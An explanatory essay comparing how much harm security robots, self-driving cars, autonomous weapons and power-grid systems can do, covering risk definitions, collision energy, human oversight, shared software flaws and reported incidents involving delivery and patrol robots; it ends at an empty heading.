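# How much harm can an artificial agent do? Security robots, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and power grids compared

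## What do hazard, severity and risk mean for a machine that acts on its own?

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016, Center for a New American Security) defines an autonomous system as a machine or program that, once somebody switches it on, performs a task by itself. This definition includes toasters and thermostats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a system is more or less autonomous relative to the control that people keep over it, and calling it autonomous does not imply that it has a mind or is responsible for what it does.

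We compare four kinds of autonomous system. A security robot patrols a shopping centre or car park, films what it passes and alerts a guard. A self-driving car carries passengers through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. A learning system on a power grid forecasts demand, or proposes or makes changes to the flow of power.

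The software in all four systems can make similar mistakes, misclassifying a sensor reading and causing the machine to act on the error. A patrol robot that registers a child as empty floor may bruise her, as one reportedly did to a toddler at Stanford Shopping Center in 2016. A car with the same fault may kill her. A weapon may fire on a bus, and a grid program may, in a bad case, help to cut off electricity to people who have never heard of it. Why does the same kind of error do little harm in some systems but cause disaster in others?

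Scharre uses the term inherent hazard for what could happen if a system did its task wrongly. He says it depends on the surroundings as well as the task, so a driverless car is a much smaller hazard on a closed track than among pedestrians. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a US National Science Foundation workshop, organised by Rajeev Alur, whose participants agreed that surroundings matter. A robot that spills water in a laboratory, they noted, does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. They added that scale matters too, since one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that all have the same fault. Describing these differences more precisely requires the vocabulary of safety engineers, who distinguish several things that ordinary speech calls danger.

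### One robot, with numbers

Harm has to be defined first. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the British Office for Product Safety and Standards also counts economic loss, and can include the failure to deliver a benefit. The difference hardly matters for the patrol robot, but it matters a good deal for the power grid, because a blackout that injures nobody and breaks nothing is harm under the British definition and arguably not under the international one. Choosing the narrower definition can therefore lower the grid's place in a ranking of harm.

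A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving mass or a live warhead. It exists even when nothing goes wrong. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, and exposure is how many people are within reach of the hazard, and for how long.

ISO/IEC break down the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In an invented example, the hazard is the moving mass of a patrol robot in a shopping centre. On 300 days a year, 1,000 people a day walk within its reach for a few seconds each, so the exposure is 300,000 passes a year. If the robot fails to detect the person and keeps rolling in one pass out of 10,000, there are 30 hazardous events a year. If the person steps aside nine times out of ten, there are three collisions a year.

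Collisions differ in severity. Suppose that out of every 3,000 collisions, 2,899 cause a bruise, 100 cause a broken bone and one causes a death. We can add these harms together by measuring each in days of healthy life lost, counting 2 days for a bruise, 60 for a broken bone and 15,000 (about 41 years) for a death.

| Outcome | Times a year | Healthy days lost each time | Healthy days lost per year |
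|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 2.899 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Broken bone | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| Death | 0.001 | 15,000 | 15 |

Risk is the combination of a harm's severity and its probability. ISO/IEC define it this way, and the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American military's standard for its own equipment, has nearly the same wording. Neither definition requires multiplying severity by probability. Under this definition, the robot's risk is the first two columns of the table, which show the frequent bruise alongside the rare death.

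Expected harm is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For this robot, it is about 27 healthy days lost a year, more than half of them from an event expected once in a thousand years of operation. Many engineers call this number "the risk", though the word has other meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common senses, including the unwanted event, its cause and its probability alone, and traces the use for an expected value to an influential 1975 study of reactor safety. Some risk analysts now accept only that meaning. The number is useful, but it depends on how much weight somebody chooses to give bruises relative to deaths. If we count only deaths, the robot's expected harm is 0.001 deaths a year.

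The worst credible outcome is the most severe result that a known chain of events could produce, however rare. For this robot it is one death. The detector misses a small child, the robot knocks her backwards, and her head strikes a stone floor. Each of these events is familiar. The outcome has to be credible because, with enough imagination, one could link a patrol robot to a city-wide fire. Deciding which chains of events are credible takes judgement, and informed people will disagree about them for a new kind of machine.

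A second invented machine controls something many people depend on. Once in a million years it fails disastrously and kills 1,000 people. Its expected harm is 0.001 deaths a year, the same as the robot's, but its worst credible outcome involves a thousand times as many deaths. We can't tell from these figures alone which measure should count for more.

The probabilities are the least reliable part of these risk estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that engineers can treat a component's failure rate as known when it has a long and well-documented history of use, whereas experts' estimates for a new type of component need continual revision. For most new robots, the "one pass in 10,000" is an estimate of the second kind. The US Department of Defense holds that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine at best and cannot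 be derived from historical data. Its standard therefore grades software by the severity of what could happen and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

Multiplying the probabilities of several events can give the wrong answer if the events are not independent. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire can destroy them together. Our robot calculation has a similar problem, because we multiplied one in 10,000 by one in ten as if they were independent. If the detector is worst at picking out small children, and small children are also the slowest to step aside, there will be more than three collisions a year, and the victims will more often be small children, whom collisions hurt most.

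### What "self-learning" covers

A self-learning system gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas older programs follow rules written by people. Most such systems now use neural networks, which, as Scharre explains, learn from large data sets and can end up opaque even to their designers. The term does not specify whether the system keeps learning once it is in use, which is the more important point for safety and can be arranged in three ways.

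The maker of a frozen model trains it and fixes its internal numbers before delivery, so it responds to a given input as it did in testing. The tests stay valid as long as the surroundings resemble those in which the maker ran them, but the model does not adapt when streets and crowds change.

A maker-updated model is also frozen in the field, but the maker occasionally trains a new version and sends it out. Each release needs fresh testing because it can introduce a new fault in every copy overnight, as quickly as it can fix an old one.

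A model that learns in use goes on altering its own internal numbers while it works. Scharre's examples are robots that teach themselves how to move around and the Nest thermostat, which adapts to a household. Two copies that left the factory identical may behave differently a month later, so a test certifies the machine only as it was on the day of the test. (A robot that draws up a map of a new building is not learning in this sense. It is storing facts, and the model that interprets its cameras stays as it was.)

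Makers disclose little about which arrangement their machines use, and "self-learning" on a sales brochure is poor evidence that a machine learns in use, so these classifications are tentative. Robotaxi companies appear to use maker-updated models: they train on recorded and simulated driving, test a release and then install it across the fleet. Patrol robots also seem to get software updates from the manufacturer, though manufacturers seldom reveal how much of the software they train and how much they write by hand. The autonomous weapon Scharre describes selects targets by criteria that people have programmed in advance, so it is a frozen system if it learns at all. But his account dates from 2016, and armed forces publish little about newer guidance software. Power grids probably most often use a forecasting model that engineers retrain now and then, while controllers that learn as they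 operate seem to be found mostly in research.

### Who can step in

How a system learns is separate from whether a person can stop it. A land mine doesn't learn, yet nobody supervises it once it is armed. Scharre distinguishes three forms of human control.

A machine may need a person to approve each action, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". For example, a grid program proposes a switching operation, then waits for an operator in the control room to accept or reject it. This works only if the person has enough information to judge the proposal, and Scharre warns against approval that is merely a formality.

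A person may instead be "on the loop", watching the machine as it acts and able to halt it. Some delay is unavoidable, because the person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the command. Suppose a guard watching our patrol robot by camera needs three seconds to press the stop button, but the robot will cover the last metre to a child in one second. The guard can't prevent the collision, but he may still stop the robot from rolling over the child. Scharre sees human fail-safes in general as a way to limit the damage after a failure has begun. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it.

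In the remaining case, no person can intervene in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only after coming home. If the owner can check and change the temperature with a phone app, the same thermostat counts as supervised for as long as somebody is watching it. A steering wheel in a driverless car seems to allow supervision, but at motorway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive driver, Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control". A machine's form of control therefore depends on the situation as well as the equipment, and the same robot can go from supervised to unsupervised when the guard stops watching it.

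Sources define "semi-autonomous" differently, which has caused confusion. Scharre uses it for a system that waits for approval before acting. The Department of Defense uses it for software that acts without waiting but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, and reserves "autonomous" for software that leaves no such time. It is safer to describe what the person can do than to rely on the label.

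### Failure, intended harm and takeover

A machine can hurt people in three ways: it can fail, its user can use it to do harm on purpose, or an outsider can seize control of it.

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, where the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. A system can fail in this way without breaking. Suppose a maker tests a patrol robot in an empty warehouse, and a manager then sends it into a crowd of children. The robot works just as it did in the warehouse. ISO/IEC call such cases reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about, and they expect designers to allow for it. Deployment in the wrong place therefore counts as failure, even though the fault lies with the person who chose the place.

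The comparison of the four settings mainly concerns failure, not intended harm. A weapon that destroys the target its commander meant it to destroy has worked. It fails when it hits its own side, civilians, or anything else its users did not intend to hit. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction, counting only unintentional death, injury and damage as a mishap (with an exception for environmental effects of planned events). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI remarks that some objections to autonomous weapons seem to amount to saying that weapons kill. If intended harm counted, weapons would top any ranking by definition, and there would be little left to compare.

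Takeover by an outsider is harder to classify. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. He reasonably lists hacking among the causes of failure, since a hijacked car is not doing what its operator wants. *Science of Safe AI* puts safety against adversaries in a separate category, which is better for comparing harm. The "one pass in 10,000" in the patrol robot example is the rate of chance accidents. It doesn't predict what an attacker will do, because he can wait for the busiest hour of the year and try every copy of the machine on the same afternoon. The severity estimate remains more useful, because the robot's weight doesn't depend on who controls it.

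## Why do weight, speed, reaction time and connections change the size of the harm?

A moving machine can injure somebody because motion gives it energy, which engineers call kinetic energy. It equals half the machine's mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

Kinetic energy is in joules when mass is in kilograms and speed is in metres per second. Doubling the weight doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it.

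An early version of the K5, a patrol robot from the American company Knightscope, weighed 300 pounds (136 kg), according to the blog Spybusters (2014). Knightscope's *K5* data sheet gives the current model's weight as 420 pounds (191 kg) and its top speed as 3 mph (1.34 metres per second), an ordinary walking pace. If the early version moved equally fast, its kinetic energy was ½ × 136 × 1.34², or about 120 joules. The current model's is about 170 joules at top speed. A two-tonne car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) has about 180,000 joules, roughly 1,500 times as much as the lighter robot. The car is about 15 times as heavy and moves ten times as fast, and because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the extra speed multiplies it by 100.

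It would be a mistake to conclude that the car hurts a child 1,500 times as badly. A heavy machine that hits a light body keeps most of its energy and rolls on. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, allow for this by working with a combined mass:

m = 1 ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here m₁ is the mass of the machine and m₂ the mass of whatever it hits. The combined mass is always less than the lighter of the two. For a 15 kg child, treated crudely as one solid lump, it is 13.5 kg if the 136 kg robot hits her and 14.9 kg if the car does. Putting those masses into the energy formula gives the most energy that can go into deforming the two bodies in the collision itself, about 12 joules for the robot and 1,340 for the car. The ratio between car and robot drops from 1,500 to about 110, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from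 speed.

Paez-Granados and Billard found the same pattern when they simulated robots hitting a child's head. Above about 20 kg, extra weight made little difference, while robots under 10 kg were much safer. Weight seemed to matter somewhat more in their crash tests on the chest. In tests with a child-sized dummy at 3.1 metres per second, the chance of serious injury was 32 per cent with a 60 kg robot and 51 per cent with a 133 kg robot. The peak forces were almost equal, but the heavier robot pushed the ribs in further.

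### What a body can take

Energy figures leave out which part of the body the machine hits and how sharp its edges are. Safety engineers therefore limit force and pressure as well. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, prints them for 29 points on the body. These are some of the values for a robot that clamps a person against something:

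| Body part | Greatest force (newtons) | Greatest pressure (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |

Sixty-five newtons is about the weight of a 6.6 kg object. For a brief knock, where the person is free to move away, the limits double for most of the body but not for the skull or face.

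A robot has to stay within the limits in both columns. Suppose it presses with a force of 140 newtons on somebody's breastbone, where the pressure limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre. If the force is spread over a pad of 10 square centimetres, the pressure is only 14, but through an edge of one square centimetre it is 140, which is over the limit. Padding solves that problem, but a large soft surface can still overload deeper tissue or, as DGUV points out, knock the person over.

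The pressure limits have stronger evidence behind them than the force limits. They are based on a study of 100 volunteers, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that they mark the onset of pain, well short of injury. DGUV set them at the third quartile of the volunteers' results, so about three in four had begun to feel pain at the limit. The force limits come from a literature survey. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has since tested more than 100 people, calls the limits in the specification preliminary and says nobody had verified them on human subjects. That criticism applies more to the force limits than to the pressure limits.

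In 2025 the specification's content moved into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions confirms that the limits are now in the second part of the standard. But the standard's scope excludes law enforcement, as well as service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). The limits therefore don't apply to a patrol robot that bumps into people in a shopping centre.

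Crash tests show how far outside them such a bump could fall. Paez-Granados and Billard ran a mobility robot into two dummies, one the size of a child of three to five and one the size of an average man. At 3.1 metres per second, the 60 kg version hit the child's chest with a peak force of 1,260 newtons, four and a half times what the industrial limits allow for a brief knock to the chest. The heavier version gave the child a 14 per cent chance of serious head injury and the man a 33 per cent chance of a broken shin. At 1.5 metres per second or less, the blow itself posed no significant risk of serious injury to the child. (The child figures are rough, because the researchers had to scale many of them from adult data.)

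The harm in a collision depends on how fast the robot and the person approach each other. The K5's top speed is just below 1.5 metres per second, but if a child runs towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they meet at 2.8, close to the fastest speed tested. A soft covering would help. In the researchers' simulations, rubber cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82 per cent.

A person knocked over by a robot can be hurt more by the fall than by the blow. In seven of the 14 tests with the child dummy, and in one of three with the adult, hitting the concrete floor would probably have caused a serious head injury, and low speed did not prevent this. By a rough calculation, an 81.5 kg man's centre of gravity drops by about 0.9 metres when he falls, which releases some 720 joules, six times the energy of our patrol robot. Gravity supplies this energy, so the robot only has to tip him over. But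 a dummy can't put out a hand or take a step to recover, so the tests probably overstate how often a healthy adult would land on his head. They may be closer to the truth for a frail person who doesn't see the robot coming.

Weight matters most in crushing, because a trapped body can't move away from the machine. Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues examined 2,452 people in Japan who were hit by vehicles while lying in the road (*Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, 2021). Almost a third died. The odds of death were much higher even at impact speeds of 10 to 20 km/h, and nearly three times as high when the vehicle was a truck.

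### Speed and the death of pedestrians

A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with the speed of the car. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted a curve to 202 American crashes in which the front of a car, pickup or SUV struck somebody aged 16 or over. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (IIHS, 2024), a summary from the insurers' institute where they work, puts the risk of death at 1 per cent at 20 mph, 19 per cent at 35 mph and more than 80 per cent at 50 mph.

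Between 20 and 50 mph the car's kinetic energy grows about sixfold, while the risk of death grows more than eightyfold. The curve has an S shape. At low speeds most bodies survive, at high speeds hardly any do, and a few miles an hour matter most in between. For an average pedestrian and vehicle, Monfort and Mueller's formula is approximately

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.28 − 0.123(v − 42.8)))

where p is the probability of death and v the impact speed in kilometres per hour. At 30 mph (48 km/h) it gives about 7 per cent. A car that brakes from 30 to 20 mph before it hits somebody has therefore cut the risk of death to about a seventh, even though it failed to avoid the collision.

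The shape of the vehicle also affects the harm. According to IIHS, a pickup of typical height had a 62 per cent chance of causing serious injury at 27 mph, against 30 per cent for a typical car, because a tall front strikes the torso. Deaths followed the same pattern, but there were so few crashes that this could be chance.

Different crash data give different curves. Monfort and Mueller estimate a 10 per cent risk of death at 31 mph. An earlier American curve, from crashes in the 1990s, reaches that risk at 24 mph, and a recent German one at about 35. Crash databases contain too many severe cases because mild ones often go unreported, so Monfort and Mueller adjusted for this statistically. Their sample leaves out children and any vehicle moving at less than 5 km/h. The K5's top speed is 4.8 km/h, so we can't use the curve to estimate how often a patrol robot would kill.

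### Time before correction

A machine that goes on failing can do its damage again and again. Scharre therefore makes damage potential depend on both the inherent hazard and the time between the start of the failure and its correction. (For weapons he adds the rate of attack, the ammunition on board and the range.)

Correction time starts when the failure starts, which may be well before anyone notices. The table shows how much a machine can do before it is corrected, if nothing else intervenes. The program's rate of ten commands a second is invented.

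| System | In two seconds | In one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot at 3 mph | 2.7 metres | 80 metres |
| Car at 30 mph | 27 metres | 800 metres |
| Program sending ten commands a second | 20 commands | 600 commands |

A guard standing beside the robot has a fair chance of catching it within two seconds. In that time, the car travels about six times its own length. A supervisor who needs five seconds to judge each of the program's commands can check 12 in a minute, while 588 others go out unread. Scharre makes the general point that the potential for damage stays high when a system works much faster than people react, even if a person is watching and has the authority to intervene.

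Automatic devices can be far quicker. According to a 2012 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, summarised in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, the force of a robot collision depends partly on how fast the robot detects contact and how fast its moving part can brake. If our patrol robot takes a tenth of a second to detect a touch and then stops instantly, it moves another 13 centimetres. Stopping that quickly may not prevent a bruise, but it will usually keep the robot from rolling over somebody. The device has to work, though, and it helps only with the kinds of failure its designers foresaw.

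A person can notice a fault quickly and still fail to correct it. In Scharre's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice disabled the airspeed indicators, the autopilot switched itself off, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they misread its behaviour from then on and made a series of errors that stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames automation whose workings the crew could not see. If correction time ends when the crew notices the fault, it was 11 seconds here, even though nobody ever put things right.

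Even if nobody corrects it, a machine usually stops eventually because it finishes its task or runs out of power. This limits the damage it can do, though the limit is very high for some machines. A patrol robot that works for three hours between charges, for example, can't cause harm continuously for a week.

### The same flaw in every copy

Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line, and all eight aircraft failed together because they ran the same program. Eight different types of aircraft would be very unlikely to have the same problem on the same day.

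A shared flaw of this kind changes how failures cluster, and can do so without changing their average number. Suppose 500 patrol robots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the causes are unrelated (a worn wheel here, a dirty sensor there), one robot fails every two days on average, and five or more fail on the same day about once in 16 years. Now suppose the robots are mechanically perfect but share a software flaw, and the condition that triggers it occurs everywhere at once on one day in a thousand. The average is still one failure every two days, but there are no failures for years and then 500 in a day.

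The second pattern is usually worse. A company with ten technicians can easily deal with one robot breakdown every other day. If 500 robots break down together, most have to wait for repair, so the correction time grows with the number of failures. Hospitals and fire brigades face the same difficulty if the failures hurt people.

Whether a shared flaw makes all copies of a robot fail at once depends on what triggers it. A date, a faulty update or a lost network connection can affect every copy at the same time. If the trigger is a rare sight, such as a child in an unusual costume, each robot fails only when it meets one. The harm then builds up over months, which gives the maker time to correct every copy, provided that somebody reports the early cases and the maker recognises them as the same fault.

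Most large programs probably contain flaws. Scharre cites studies that found 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest rate would mean about 2,000 errors in every aircraft. Most of them may never matter, and the estimate doesn't apply directly to a neural network, whose behaviour depends more on learned numbers than on lines of code. But copies of a network share those numbers, so a flaw in them can also appear in every copy.

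### Connections and normal accidents

A machine can also harm people it never comes near, if other things depend on it. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of how failures spread. It grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a relief valve in the cooling system stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Because another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water when it had too little, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

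Perrow thought that two features together make such accidents unavoidable. One is complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and the operators can't see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the library stays open if a lecture is cancelled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so the operators can't tell what is happening and have no time to find out. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He also warned that adding safety devices creates more interactions, and can cause accidents as well as prevent them.

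If Perrow is right, better management will not be enough. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict procedures set in advance, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. Scharre accepts the broad conclusion for autonomous weapons, arguing that design, testing and training can reduce the risk of such accidents but not eliminate it.

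Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. They called these high-reliability organisations. They found that officers on a carrier give the orders in quiet periods, but during intense flying, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, watch each other's work and report their own mistakes. The researchers took this as evidence that an organisation can be both disciplined and flexible.

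The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found a series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. The dispute is still hard to settle, because a long run without disaster may be due to good organisation or to luck, and if a disaster does come, defenders of high reliability can say the organisation had let its standards slip.

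For autonomous machines, the Berkeley findings seem most useful where people have time to apply them. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and can wave off an aircraft that is still approaching. The crew's vigilance would help much less if a program took the decisive step in a hundredth of a second. A high-reliability organisation could still decide where to use the program, test it and practise switching it off.

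The four settings differ a good deal in how tightly their parts are connected. When a patrol robot stops, the shops stay open. Road traffic has some slack because drivers can steer around one stalled car, though a fleet that stalls together may block a district. A power grid has very little slack because supply and demand must match from moment to moment, and a local failure can cascade to affect people hundreds of miles away.

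### Multiplying the causes

We can combine several of these causes in a simple product, meant only as an illustration:

harm = harm per hour of failure × correction time in hours × number of copies

Suppose a software update gives 500 driverless cars a flaw that injures one person per 1,000 hours of driving. The cars run day and night, and the company takes 48 hours to recognise the flaw and withdraw them. On average, the flaw would cause 0.001 × 48 × 500, or 24, injuries. If the company withdrew the cars within one hour, the average would be 0.5. A single car with the same flaw would injure an average of 0.048 people in 48 hours, so its owner would most likely never learn that anything was wrong.

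The product gives the harm once a flaw is present, without including the chance of a flaw. It also rests on the assumption that harm occurs at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a large fleet over two days but not for a single collision, which is over before anyone can react. A shorter correction time can't undo that collision and can only prevent the next one. The three factors also aren't independent, since 500 simultaneous failures take longer to correct than one. Some harms stop growing when the machine runs out of power or nobody is left within its reach.

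The formula works least well for connections, because they make the harm per hour change over time. A ten-minute blackout is a nuisance in most homes. After two days, people who rely on breathing machines may have run out of batteries, and hospitals may be short of fuel for their generators. Multiplying the harm of the first hour by 48 would give far too low a figure.

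## What harm have patrol and delivery robots done in public spaces?

Robots that patrol shopping centres or deliver takeaway food have mostly caused bruises, cuts and broken bones. In the best-known case, a Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 300 pounds hit 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, on 7 July 2016.

In The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016), Tiffany Teng says that a security robot knocked her toddler son face down and then rolled over his right foot. She screamed and pushed against it but couldn't stop it, and her husband had to pull the boy away. An ambulance crew found him all right but advised seeing a doctor. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) reports that the foot swelled but did not break. The boy also had a scraped leg.

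Knightscope gave a different account, which Crowe (2016) printed in full in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. According to the company, the child ran towards the robot, it veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its front. The company said the robot stopped, the child fell, and the robot resumed its patrol once his parents had fetched him and the path was clear. Knightscope cited the robot's records, which contained no vibration alert and no sign that the motors had met an obstacle. According to Gizmodo's *Shopping Centre Suspends Security Robot After It Clobbered A Toddler* (2016), Knightscope claimed that the K5 should have registered a vibration if it had run over the child's foot.

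Those records don't show whether the robot touched the foot. We would expect no alert if it never did, but also if its sensors were too coarse to detect a toddler's foot under a heavy machine. The second possibility is more worrying, because the safeguard would then fail for the people who most need it. The swollen foot fits the mother's account better, though a child can hurt his foot in a fall. If she is right, the correction time ended only when the father pulled his son clear.

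The parents also said a guard had told them that the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier. The shopping centre did not comment on this, and Knightscope said it had heard of no similar incident, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The centre took its K5s out of service while it investigated. Knightscope publicly apologised for what it called a "freakish accident" and invited the family to its headquarters.

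### Falls, a fright and a reported kick

Other people have been hurt more seriously than the toddler, usually because they fell. On 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled delivery robot made by Starship Technologies crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. As she tried to walk behind it, it reversed into her lower leg and knocked her down, according to the lawsuit described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). According to the police report obtained by 404 Media for *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot began to drive away, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground.

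Perez is suing for what she calls severe and permanent injuries. Mail.ru's *В США женщина судится с производителем роботов после столкновения на парковке*, relaying a New York Post story, mentions a fractured spine. The police had noted a cut about 10 cm long on her left arm, so the fracture rests on her later claim. The lawsuit also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her. If someone was steering, the accident is little evidence about the safety of autonomous driving.

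Even a slow robot can cause a serious bicycle crash, because the cyclist's own speed can supply most of the energy. Conor Shannon, 32, was riding home in Jersey City on 22 October 2025 when a robot made by the company Avride entered the bike lane in front of him. He flew over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). A witness told News 12 that the robot had pulled directly into his path. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, reports that the robot's top speed is 8 km/h and that Avride promises on its website that it stops immediately when an unexpected object appears, so that collisions never happen. Stopping may not prevent a collision in a bike lane, however, because the robot is still in the cyclist's way.

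On 5 March 2026, a humanoid robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman, who then went to hospital. The robot, which was advertising an education centre, had stopped behind her in a narrow lane while she was checking her phone. When she turned round, its lights alarmed her and she felt unwell. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that the police found no contact and no injury, and filed no charges. The robot was partly preprogrammed and partly remote-controlled, and staff were supervising it. A fright that needs hospital treatment is arguably damage to health, but nobody could have predicted it from the robot's weight.

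The evidence is weakest for a kick by a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, reports that the robot kicked a small child in the belly at a show. The extent of any injury is unclear. It is also unclear whether the robot generated the movement autonomously, replayed a programmed routine or was controlled remotely by a person, so the kick should not yet be counted as an autonomous system's failure.

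### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, in darkness and rush-hour traffic, a Starship robot working for the delivery service Bolt and a bus collided at a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, and passengers were injured. The bus driver and other road users said the robot entered the crossing on red, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said the robot had misread the signals. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, he says that the darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. The pedestrian and car signals also lined up from the robot's position, making them harder to tell apart. He thought the lack of oncoming vehicles might have contributed to its decision to cross.

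The bus driver saw something moving in front of him and braked sharply. Several standing passengers fell. The bus hit the robot anyway and pushed it along the road.

The city's transport company, TLT, said up to nine people were injured. Most of the injuries were probably slight. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, a TLT board member says nobody on the bus asked for an ambulance and that the bus continued on its route, though one passenger later complained about their health. The driver was too shaken to finish his shift. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, grades the case as a minor injury.

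Even so, the robot could hardly have hurt nine people by running into them. If it weighed 35 kg and moved at 6 km/h (assumed but plausible figures), its kinetic energy was about 50 joules. A grown man releases more than ten times as much by falling over. The energy that hurt the passengers came from the moving bus and their own falls, and the robot only triggered its release. The harm therefore depended on the bus's speed and how many people were standing. The TLT board member thought the consequences would have been much worse if the stop had been more sudden. A worst credible outcome for a delivery robot should include a bus or lorry swerving into a crowd, which could kill several people.

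TLT said the robot then left the scene. Starship replied that the robot had contacted the company's support team, who moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. It said the team thought the situation was clear because the bus had left and no emergency vehicles had come. Estonian rules require the operator to alert the emergency services if it can recognise, for instance through a camera, that somebody is hurt. A camera on a robot in the road would probably not show people falling over inside a bus.

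Aaviksoo also said that Starship doesn't watch its robots constantly, because with several thousand of them this would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. Staff take over when necessary. That arrangement works when a robot gets stuck and its software detects the problem. It works badly when the software mistakes a red light for permission to cross, because the program then registers nothing wrong and nobody is called in. (FOX 10 Phoenix reports that Arizona law requires an agent who actively monitors each delivery robot. Aaviksoo's remark doesn't tell us how Starship was running its robots there in 2023.)

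Other Starship robots may share the flaw that caused the misreading. Starship sent its robots around the junction while it investigated, and planned a software change. According to the company's figures in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), its robots had crossed there successfully more than 4,000 times. At a rate of one failure in 4,000 crossings, 2,700 robots each crossing ten roads a day would run a red light about seven times a day. The true rate is probably much lower, since this junction drew attention only because an accident happened there. But crossings on red when no bus is coming would seldom make the news, and Starship has published no count of them.

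### How often do robots hurt people?

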